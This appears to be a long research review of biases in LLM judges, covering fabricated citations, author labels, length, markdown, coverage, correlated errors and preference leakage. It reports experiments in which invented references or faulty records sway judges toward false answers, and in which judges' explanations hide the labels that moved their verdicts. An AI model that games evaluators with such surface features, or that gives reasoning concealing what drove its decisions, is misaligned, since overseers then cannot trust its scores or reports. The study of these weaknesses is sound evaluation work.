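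It is much less clear that the judges check the citations. A judge can detect an impossible future publication date without any information about the paper, but detecting a wrong past year requires the real date. Yet wrong past years lowered scores more than future years did with every judge, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. This may be because random past years make a list look outdated, although the SciArena regression found no significant preference for newer citations. Swapping the web addresses had the smallest effect, between 2.0 and 4.0 points, and was significant only for Gemma and Skywork. The list still looks normal after this edit, but a reader who followed the links would notice it at once.

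None of these edits adds or removes a source, so they don't test whether greater variety causes higher scores. The only evidence for that property is an association.

### Validity

When models are explicitly asked to check references, their results depend heavily on the information available to them. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models to judge whether each of 100 bibliographic entries was valid; half were. Even with online search, average accuracy was 38%, which is worse than guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting all 50 invalid entries and 88% of the valid ones.

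Checking only that a source exists can also miss most bad citations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations of legal provisions in answers by 15 models. An LLM judge with a rubric classed 53.2% as correct and 1.6% as non-existent. The other 45.2% were real provisions that didn't support the claim, so an existence check alone would have missed about 97% of the bad citations. The judge's classification appears fairly reliable. Its flag for wrong or invented citations matched a three-person legal team's judgement in 91% of the answers the team checked, and it never flagged an answer whose citations the team had accepted.

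A source can also be real and support the claim but be out of date. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges catch this, using RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. They wrote answers citing a document that a newer one had replaced. Each judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. In some conditions, it also saw an entry from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup would have done the same.

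The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so 24 replaced documents appeared to be still in force. Given only the texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of these 24 outdated citations, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 17 and Gemma 4 26B caught 13. With the faulty record added, the judges followed it over the evidence in the texts, and the figures fell to 1, 9, 9 and 0 respectively.

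The record's apparent authority was part of the reason. Shah and colleagues either labelled the same faulty entry as an unverified note from an automated tagger or added a warning that the record was incomplete. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude then recovered most of the lost catches, though the change was not statistically significant for Claude. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13 lost catches. False alarms also returned for older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

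General quality judgments of long reports give little information about whether the citations are valid. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had judges choose the best of several research reports and found that removing the web addresses barely changed their accuracy. This doesn't settle whether adding addresses to one report would raise its score. They also analysed 52 wrong choices by hand and attributed only four (7.7%) to overlooking missing or fictional references. But the benchmark's correct answers came from rubrics for qualities such as coverage, insight and readability, with no separate criterion for accurate citation. A judge could therefore miss a fictional reference and still choose the report marked correct, in which case the analysis would not count the error.

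Developers who train research agents have responded by scoring validity separately. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, first split a report into individual claims. A judge then sees each claim next to the text of its cited sources. It rates support as full (1), partial (0.5) or none (0), and relevance as 1 or 0. The two ratings are combined by their harmonic mean, so a relevant source that only partly supports its claim earns about 0.67. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. A further term measures what share of the cited identifiers match documents that the agent actually retrieved:

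$$R_{\text{fmt}} = \frac{\text{number of cited identifiers that match a retrieved document}}{\text{number of cited identifiers}}$$

An invented reference lowers this term, and an irrelevant one earns no credit for relevance. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adapts the same design and gives no credit for support to a claim that needs a citation but lacks one. Its reward also depends on whether citations are well distributed and properly formatted. A policy could improve both without making its claims any better supported.

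### Invented references

An invented reference adds no evidence, so any increase in score it produces is an error. In one example, Ye and colleagues take the bare claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 and add a citation to page 143 of an invented book on "decimal-comparison". Lukassen and colleagues found that newer judges still react to such citations.

The effect can make a false answer beat a true one. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. They added fabricated citations and scholarly language to the wrong answers and left the right answers without any. One wrong answer, for example, cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." for the claim that phones die if charged past 100%. Across 500 such pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B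 51.0%, which is about chance.

A confident tone lowered accuracy far less. When the wrong answers were merely emphatic and the right ones hedged, the same three judges were correct 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% of the time. The judges could evidently answer most questions of this kind, so the citations and scholarly wording probably caused many of the errors.

How many is uncertain, because Yin and colleagues changed both answers in each pair. They made some right answers casual or hesitant. One denies a link between the MMR vaccine and autism but adds "not totally sure though". The study also doesn't report the judges' accuracy on the original pairs. A warning about authority bias raised accuracy to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%, but it told the judges to disregard citations and not to penalise an informal tone, so the improvement doesn't separate the effect of citations from that of tone.

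Claude did not always discount a reference it recognised as fake. When Yin and colleagues had it review its own verdicts for authority bias, it corrected only 28 of its 106 errors. Typically, it identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still concluded that its original verdict was unbiased because the cited answer was relevant to the question.

*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite effect. Adding a wrong or irrelevant authoritative reference lowered GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 3.94 on a scale from 1 to 10. The prompt gave detailed criteria and asked for step-by-step reasoning, which may have drawn attention to the bad reference. The judge also scored each answer on its own, so it didn't have to choose between an impressive false answer and a plain true one. The size of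 the drop is still puzzling, because when building the test set the researchers had kept only altered answers that a GPT-4o judge scored 9 or higher. The result shows that a reference can lower a score, but it is weak evidence about how often that happens.

The presence of a citation may matter more than its prestige. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims, each with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. Both kinds of citation raised the models' hallucination rates. Fabricated citations attached to true claims raised them most, by 3 to 22 points. The prestige of the publication and the apparent background of its authors made almost no difference. The experiment measured how models respond to claims, so it supports the findings on judges only indirectly.

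### Labels about the author

Some signs of authority lie outside the text. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) added a sentence about the origin of each text in a pair, such as a statement that a human expert in the field had written it, and left the texts themselves unchanged. The judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were given 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench.

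The measure was how far verdicts moved when the two labels changed places. On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the label said "expert" and the second answer's source was "unknown". With the labels reversed, it chose the same first answers 44% of the time, a shift of 18 points. The other comparisons gave these shifts in favour of the label named first:

| Judge and texts | Human over unknown | Human over LLM | LLM over unknown |
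|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ELI5 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini, ELI5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, LitBench | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| Gemini, LitBench | 6 | 22 | 5 |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank sources in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown. All the shifts fit this order, but the evidence is stronger for some parts of it than for others. The team tested the expert label only with GPT-4o on ELI5 and only against "unknown", so ranking experts above humans depends on comparing an 18-point shift with a 7-point one. The smallest shifts are net changes of three to six verdicts in 100. GPT-4o's verdicts on ELI5 were unstable by more than that. Averaged over both arrangements, it chose the first answer between 41% and 53% of the time, depending on which two labels appeared. The preference for human over LLM authorship in stories is much better supported.

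The judges' explanations never mentioned the labels and based every verdict on qualities of the text, such as clarity or completeness, so someone auditing them would have found no sign of the labels' influence.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found that a judge's explanation is a poor guide to whether a label affected its verdict. Swapping the human and LLM labels on stories shifted verdicts by between 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45 for Gemma 3 27B, but the explanations mentioned these labels at most 2% of the time. Qwen3 235B mentioned labels for the author's education in 76% of its explanations on ELI5 but only 13% on stories, although swapping them on stories shifted its verdicts by 74 points. It also mentioned labels for the author's ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 explanations, though they had almost no effect on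 its verdicts.

Swapping gender labels moved verdicts by no more than 6 points, in no consistent direction, while labels suggesting expertise or recency often moved them by much more. These experiments changed information that accompanied the text and that a writer usually can't control. They didn't test whether an answer gains as much by describing its own author as an expert.

The influence of such labels also depends on the task. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate comments containing logical fallacies. Labels attributing the comments to humans or AI affected people's judgments, while the models' evaluations stayed comparatively stable. Labels have more room to influence judgments of literary style, because style gives a judge nothing as definite to find as a fallacy.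 In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people comparing literary passages chose the AI-written one 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when they were reversed. The AI models in the same experiment also favoured passages labelled as human, so a human reader who sees the labels may not correct an AI judge's error about style.

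## Length, coverage and formatting

Writers control the length, coverage, organisation and markup of their text. *Length* is the number of words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). *Coverage* is the share of the question's parts that the text addresses. *Organisation* is how the text orders and divides its material, and *markup* is its visible formatting, such as headings, bullet points and italics.

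Describing transcription twice makes an answer about the central dogma longer, but its coverage increases only if it adds something missing, such as credit to Crick. Moving the definition to the start changes the organisation. Putting transcription and translation in bullet points changes the markup and perhaps the organisation.

### Why ordinary comparisons cannot separate these properties

Longer answers can cover more points and benefit more from headings. A judge that usually picks the longer answer may therefore be rewarding length, coverage or formatting.

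In one experiment in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and four LLM judges choose between the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons. The researchers then held each summary to about 10% of its article's length by counting the words and sending back any draft that missed the target. The average gap between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary won only 57% of the time. This drop doesn't prove that the judges were rewarding length itself, because the extra words could have contained an extra finding that the word limit also removed.

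Other data suggest that longer texts can score higher simply because they are better. In *Play Favorites* (2025), LLM judges gave longer texts higher scores, but this association effectively disappeared when the analysis controlled for human scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), length and style were the best observable predictors of which texts two Gemma judges scored differently. But shortening 24 of these texts to about 70% of their length, while keeping the technical claims, changed the gap between the judges by only 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.15 to 0.21). Removing hedges and emphatic wording had no clear effect either.

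More data of the ordinary kind would not help, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove. They start from a standard model of pairwise verdicts:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\bigl(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is a property such as its length, $c$ is the judge's preference for that property, and $\kappa$ is its preference for the answer shown first. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Suppose every answer's quality is higher by $\delta x$ and $c$ is lower by $\delta$. The difference in quality rises by $\delta(x_a - x_b)$ and the preference term falls by the same amount, so the total and every predicted verdict stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the verdicts whether long answers win because they are better or because the judge prefers length. For the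 same reason, we can't detect an error shared by a panel's judges from their scores. Across 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues could change $c$, readjust the quality estimates and get exactly the same fit, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

The same judge can look biased toward longer answers on one set of texts and unbiased on another. On the ordinary part of LLMBar, a benchmark with agreed correct choices, the longer answer is better in 56% of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer in 55%. In one of the parts designed to mislead judges, the longer answer is better in only 13% of pairs, but GPT-4o-mini still chose it in 40%.

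One solution is to show the judge a long and a short version of the same content. If the extra words don't change the quality, the two quality terms cancel and only $c$ and the effect of order remain.

### Added words and added content

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) built such pairs from 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and following instructions, using texts written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 50 *expansion pairs*, the shorter answer averages 64 words and the longer about 178, with more elaboration but no new facts. In 25 *truncation pairs*, a complete answer of about 485 words is paired with the same answer cut to roughly 40% of its length. A judge that rewards only length will choose the longer text in both kinds of pair, while one that rewards coverage has a reason to do so only in the truncation pairs.

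To test the effect of markup, Soumik wrote each answer once in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type, and once in plain prose with the same content. Soumik ran the five judges on each pair in both orders between April and June 2025. The bias scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other version. Judges could declare a tie, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

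| Judge | Bias towards the longer version (expansion) | Complete answer chosen (truncation) | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |

All five judges nearly always chose the complete answer over the truncated one, but only three favoured elaboration that added no facts. Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, and GPT-4o's is a net difference of two, so neither score is good evidence that the judge prefers brevity.

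Soumik reports that in 16 of the expansion pairs, about a third, the intended expansion came out shorter than the original answer. Soumik kept these pairs and scored the verdicts by which text was actually longer, so they don't test padding in the intended way.

The preference for elaboration also depended on the prompt. In another condition, the judges had to reason step by step and score both answers on five criteria, including completeness. A win counted only if the judge chose the same answer after the order was swapped. All five judges then favoured the longer version, from +0.14 for Claude to +0.56 for Llama. Asking about completeness may lead a judge to mistake elaboration for coverage.

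Xu and colleagues tested 15 judges on answers assembled from true and false statements, so they knew how good each answer was. In some answers, they added an authoritative-sounding but uninformative clause to each statement. Cheaper judges mostly favoured these clauses, while the strongest were barely affected. The fitted estimates give an elaborated answer an 86% chance of beating an equally good plain one when Llama 3.1 8B is the judge, 53% with GPT-5.1 and 51% with Claude Opus 4.8, though the Opus estimate comes from a single set of 30 answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the plain answer, giving the elaborated one a 38% chance.

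In a separate test using pairs of answers with the same content, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer every time, but adding obvious filler made an answer less likely to be chosen. The model was evidently responding to the appearance of substance rather than to word count.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges run on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts. The correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every judge. Several of these models also appear in Soumik's table, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had a correlation of 0.001 on MT-Bench but an expansion bias of +0.44 in Soumik's table.

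Norman and colleagues compared separately written answers, not versions of the same answer, so the two measurements are different. If the longer answers on MT-Bench also had more faults, those faults could hide a preference for elaboration, but the study doesn't test this. The prompts also differed, and Norman and colleagues limit their conclusion to the one pairwise prompt they used.

The evidence that judges reward added content is more consistent. In a regression on SciArena data, Hou and colleagues separated an answer's length from its unique content, meaning content the other answer lacks. With human researchers, one standard deviation more unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 points, and length had no significant effect. All four LLM judges rewarded unique content much more strongly than the humans did. The judges differed on length. Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured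 longer answers, but Skywork showed almost no preference. The content measure compares the meanings of the words in the two answers, so it also counts irrelevant additions.

Models may also give higher scores to answers that mention many topics but say little about each. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) compared answers that make a few specific claims with versions that make many vague ones. For example, a specific answer about exercise might explain how it reduces visceral fat and inflammation, while a vague one might say that it helps with weight, health and well-being.

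The researchers collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose the vague version more often than people did. However, all four reward models learned from the same collection of preference data, so their agreement is weak evidence about judges trained differently.

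### Markdown and other formatting

For four of Soumik's five judges, markup had a larger effect than expansion, and for Llama the two effects were about equal. Whether favouring markup is an error depends on what readers prefer. Soumik and one volunteer read 30 of the pairs, with the markdown displayed as formatted text, and chose the version they would rather use. They chose markdown in 57% of 60 verdicts. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama's 73% understates how much it differed from the human readers, because it chose prose in only 3% of pairs and declared a tie in the rest.

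The human sample is very small, and one of the two readers had designed the study. The two readers agreed on 53% of pairs, barely more than chance, and the margin of error on the 57% is about 13 points. That margin is too small to explain the gap for the Gemini models and Claude, but Llama's 73% is only just outside it.

The preference for markdown also varied with the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude always chose it for mathematics questions. For creative writing, Gemini's bias fell to +0.25 and Claude's to zero, while GPT-4o favoured prose (−0.45). Each figure comes from ten questions. Soumik notes that lists and headings may make technical answers easier to read, in which case part of the apparent bias is a response to quality.

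Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people and models agreed more closely about lists. Their reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but disagreed with the human majority in only about 15%. The results may differ because of the questions, the readers or the formatting. Soumik's pairs used headings and bold type as well as lists. Neither experiment separates the effect of markup from the effect of organisation, because turning prose into a list also divides it into distinct points.

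Judges differ more on some smaller details. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how changes in 18 surface features related to changes in five judges' scores. Greater length and more italics went with higher scores from all five. Special characters raised scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B but lowered scores from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

### Finding preferences without a list of suspects

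These experiments can find only the preferences that researchers thought to test. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) instead searched for differences between answers that predict verdicts. The study used 27,734 pairs of answers from three collections of human preferences, excluding questions with an objectively correct answer. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash then chose between the answers in each pair.

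The method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. It then subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's to capture how they differ. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four at a time. Because it can use so few at once, each feature tends to represent one recognisable contrast, such as answering a request versus refusing it.

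The features are unnamed at first, so GPT-5.1 reads the five pairs in which a feature is strongest and describes the contrast. GPT-5 mini then applies the description to 100 other pairs, and the researchers check whether its choices match the feature's direction more often than chance would explain. Of the 32 descriptions, 18 passed.

To estimate how a feature affects verdicts, Wedgwood and colleagues fit

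$$P(\text{answer wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma x)$$

where $D$ is 1 if the feature points towards the answer and 0 if it points towards its rival, and $x$ is the difference in word count. The effect of the feature is the average change in this probability when $D$ goes from 0 to 1 and $x$ stays the same.

The judges agreed with one another on about 82% of pairs, but with humans on only 68% to 70.5%. If two judges each matched the human verdict 70% of the time and their disagreements with it were independent, they would agree with each other on only 58% of pairs ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). So the judges largely disagree with humans on the same pairs. Some of these disagreements may not be errors by the judges, because human votes are noisy and some voters may have been careless.

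On one feature, all three judges favoured answers that focused on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, while people favoured flexibility and acceptance of uncertainty. On another, judges and people both preferred emotions and empathy to talk of personal growth and resilience, but the judges' preference was stronger by at least seven points. The regression adjusts for word count, so length is unlikely to explain these results, but they are still associations. The preference for concrete processes concerns an answer's subject and attitude, so it is compatible with the preference for vague claims that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

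Wedgwood and colleagues also applied the method to Reddit posts asking for academic advice, with GPT-5.1 as the only judge. It favoured longer and more formal replies, while Reddit users favoured shorter and more casual ones. Across the academic and legal posts, GPT-5.1 agreed with the users on about 30% of pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. Text that scores well with a judge may therefore appeal less to a particular audience.

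### Long research reports

Judges seem to make more mistakes about what a long report should cover than about how it looks. For *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu and colleagues collected 866 reports in 331 groups, each with two to four reports on the same question. Annotators who had a PhD or were studying for one checked the rubric scores used to choose the best report in each group.

The 52 wrong choices that they analysed by hand came from Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in cases that at least two of the three had misjudged:

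| Main cause of the wrong choice | Share |
|---|---|
| Judging by features unrelated to the rubric | 63.5% |
| Treating organisation, length or formatting as quality | 7.7% |
| Gaps or mistakes in the judge's own knowledge | 7.7% |
| Overlooking missing or fictional references | 7.7% |
| Other, all of them Gemini verdicts without any reasoning | 13.5% |

In one example, two reports compared ways of improving small language models using reinforcement learning or distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The rubric gave the most weight to explaining why distillation works better. The report that explained this earned 10 of 18 points, and the other earned 6. All three judges chose the lower-scoring report for its recent sources and concrete benchmark results.

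All three judges relied on features unrelated to the rubric about equally often, which looks like shared error. DeepSeek-V3 made about 80% of the errors over organisation, length or formatting, which suggests a weakness specific to that judge. But some of the apparent shared error may be reasonable disagreement, because a judge without the rubric has to choose its own criteria. A reader who wanted recent benchmark results might also have chosen the second report.

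Errors over form may also be more common than 7.7%. Liu and colleagues grouped only reports whose lengths, excluding web addresses, were within 10% of each other, so length had little chance to decide a verdict. (But their example of such an error involves a report four times the size of its rival, which is hard to reconcile with that limit.) The classification also relies on the judges' stated reasons, and judges can respond to formatting without mentioning it, as they did with labels about the author.

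The type of report also matters. When an LLM classified all the wrong choices, errors over form or breadth made up about 19% of those on the Chinese-language part of the benchmark, but under 2% on the English-language scientific part. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), four strong judges generally became less accurate as texts got longer on three of six datasets, but no pattern held across all six.

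### Which preferences judges share

In the table below, "shared" means that a property mostly moves scores in the same direction across the judges tested, whether or not it makes a text better. The citation entries come from regressions by Hou and colleagues.

| Property | Across judges | Evidence from judges | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that the other answer lacks | Shared | All four judges reward it (Hou and colleagues) | Same direction, but weaker |
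| A complete answer instead of a truncated one | Shared | Five judges choose it 88% to 100% of the time (Soumik) | Not tested |
| Concrete, measurable processes | Shared | Three judges favour them; association only (Wedgwood and colleagues) | Opposite direction |
| Italics | Shared | Five judges give higher scores; association only (Yang and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Varied sources | Shared on SciArena | All four judges there, two of four on ResearchQA; association only (Hou and colleagues) | Same direction |
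| Markdown instead of prose | Mostly shared | Strong with four of five judges, weak with GPT-4o (Soumik) | Slight preference among two readers |
| Greater length | Mixed | Five judges favour it (Yang and colleagues), Skywork is nearly neutral (Hou and colleagues), and 21 judges show almost no association (Norman and colleagues) | No significant preference on SciArena |
| Elaboration without new facts | Mixed | Three of five judges favour it (Soumik); common among cheap judges, nearly absent among the strongest (Xu and colleagues) | Not tested |
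| More citations, with variety held constant | Mixed | Skywork strongly against, Llama slightly against, Gemma and Qwen without a reliable preference on SciArena (Hou and colleagues) | Against |
| Organisation or formatting as the main reason for a wrong choice between long reports | Judge-specific | About 80% of such errors come from DeepSeek-V3 (Liu and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Special characters | Judge-specific | Two judges reward them and two penalise them (Yang and colleagues) | Not tested |

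## Why different judges reward the same properties

Judges from different companies share several preferences, and each of these could have more than one cause. The judges might all favour answers with more content because such answers are better, or because the judges learned from similar data. Only in the first case does a higher score mean a better text. There are five main explanations, each with a prediction that experiments can test:

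| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The property is part of quality | Careful human readers value it about as much as judges do |
| The prompt or rubric names it | Judges value it less when the instructions leave it out |
| Human preference data taught it | People's choices show the same preference, and models value the property more after training on those choices |
| Judges learned from overlapping data or from one another's outputs | Judges make the same mistakes and favour text by related models |
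| The judge sees only the text and falls back on what is visible there | The preference weakens when the judge has a reference solution or source to check |

Judges can reward the same property for more than one reason. Rubric designers, for example, may include completeness because they consider it part of quality.

### Coverage as part of quality

The first explanation, quality, works best for coverage. The judges in Soumik's tests nearly always chose a complete answer over a truncated one, while only some of them favoured extra words that added no facts. Human researchers also rewarded content that the other answer lacked, but much less strongly than LLM judges did. Quality may therefore explain why LLM judges prefer coverage, but not why they prefer it so strongly. It also can't explain why invented references raise scores.

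Judges can also mistake a broad answer for one that covers the question. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* describes a question about simulating an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. One response of about 12,000 tokens discussed software syntax and general background at length but included only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation, which was the actual problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. This case was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is.

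### Criteria that name the property

Benchmarks for reports often name these properties in their scoring criteria. In DeepResearch Bench, a set of expert-written questions for research agents, judges score comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had judges score medical answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The source quality criterion covers how authoritative the supporting material is, but a judge that can't open the sources can only go by how authoritative they look.

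Giving judges explicit criteria can make them behave more alike. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* gave eight judges 200 reports from DeepResearch Bench, with and without a rubric. Without the rubric, individual judges agreed with human experts on 38% to 64% of pairs. With it, they agreed on 69% to 72%. But on 640 newer reports, the rubric raised average agreement only from 42% to 48%, and the judges differed more from one another than without it.

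The prompt also can't explain every preference. Hou and colleagues gave four judges the same instructions, but the judges still disagreed about citation count. In a study by Ansari and colleagues, eight models each answered 620 questions from clinicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. On average, a judge placed its own model's answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. This self-preference persisted when the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions with no rubric or other criteria. The rubric therefore can't be its only cause, but the experiment didn't test whether preferences for coverage or sources would also persist.

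### What stated criteria miss

Judges that use the same criteria will also overlook the same things. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such criteria miss about real outcomes. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, along with outcomes such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many readers upvoted a story.

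They then trained two kinds of model to predict the outcomes. One saw only a text's scores on explicit criteria, some computed by programs and others given by an LLM judge. The other could also read the text itself. Their measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the share of the predictable information that the criteria capture is

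$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

For upvotes on Reddit stories, the two AUCs were 0.665 and 0.792, so the criteria missed about 43%. In creative writing and peer review as a whole, they missed 34% to 39%. They missed less in fields where people can check more of the work, but still up to 26% on some mathematics tasks and 28% on some coding tasks.

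Writing more criteria would not have closed the gap. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, close to the estimated ceiling of 0.668. Two annotators read texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria, looking for what the criteria had missed. They most often mentioned clear writing, a twist or novelty. Novelty depends on what other people have already written, so a judge can't assess it from the text alone.

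The full model learned to predict upvotes and acceptances, which depend on fashion and popularity as well as quality, so its advantage may not come from assessing quality better. Spangher and colleagues removed the irrelevant influences they could find, such as the time of posting, but some may remain.

### Human preference data

Trained reward models provide the best evidence that preference data can teach a judge to value a property. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training for overall quality made summaries longer, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter, so the preference for length depended on what the training labels rewarded. Differences in training may also explain why Skywork, which was trained specifically to judge answers, has no clear preference for length while other judges do. Hou and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it.

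Human choices can also carry more information about presentation than about correctness. On a question-and-answer site for mathematics, Spangher and colleagues found that automated correctness checks barely predicted which answers the askers accepted (an AUC of at most 0.55). Criteria such as a brief, clear argument without gaps predicted acceptance better, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.66. Most of the answers may have been correct, so this doesn't show that people accept wrong ones. But a model trained on such choices would learn more about explanation than about correctness.

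It is less clear how much human preferences shape general-purpose judges. Developers first train a base model to predict large amounts of text, then adapt it through post-training, which often uses human preferences. If judges learned what people value during post-training, base models should be much worse than post-trained models at predicting human choices.

Spangher and colleagues compared how well base and post-trained versions of two models predict outcomes when used as judges, with prompts optimised separately for each version. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains from post-training were 0.06 on peer review, 0.05 on public comments about regulations and 0.00 on creative writing. For Gemma 3 12B, they were 0.10, 0.06 and 0.07. These modest gains suggest that base models already recognise much of what the criteria describe. However, post-training could also add a bias towards headings or long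 answers that this comparison would not detect, because the bias might have little effect on how well a judge predicts outcomes.

### Shared mistakes

If judges learned from overlapping data, they should make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, which covered 71 models, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

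Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also did so more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Replacing a panel's judges with stronger ones from different companies may therefore not make the judges' errors more independent.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Suppose this judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and no others. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the 20 questions that both miss, the judge marks 12 wrong answers as correct, and the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60. Judges in the study inflated weaker models' scores in this way, especially when the models came from the judge's own provider. They also scored stronger models too low, because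 a judge marks correct answers as wrong on questions it missed.

These results could come from overlapping training data or from the questions themselves. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is wrong, the most accurate models will all appear to make the same error. Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether models share a preference for headings or varied sources.

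### Judges and their relatives

Judges can also acquire preferences from other models, because developers often train a new model on an existing model's answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

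The leakage score compares two judges' win rates for the same student. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's excess is a fifth of that, or 20%. The score is the mean of this excess and the corresponding one for Gemini and its student. With Mistral 7B as the student model, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that supplied the training answers:

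| Relation of the judge to the source of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero even when each judged its own student, possibly because the two judges have similar preferences. The score only measures differences between judges, so it can't detect a preference that both share.

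The judges did little better than chance at recognising their own students' answers. But a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so each student's answers had distinctive patterns. Rewriting the answers to remove distinctive style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing distinctive formatting cut it to 9.8%. The same changes had a smaller effect for Llama and Gemini, lowering the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%.

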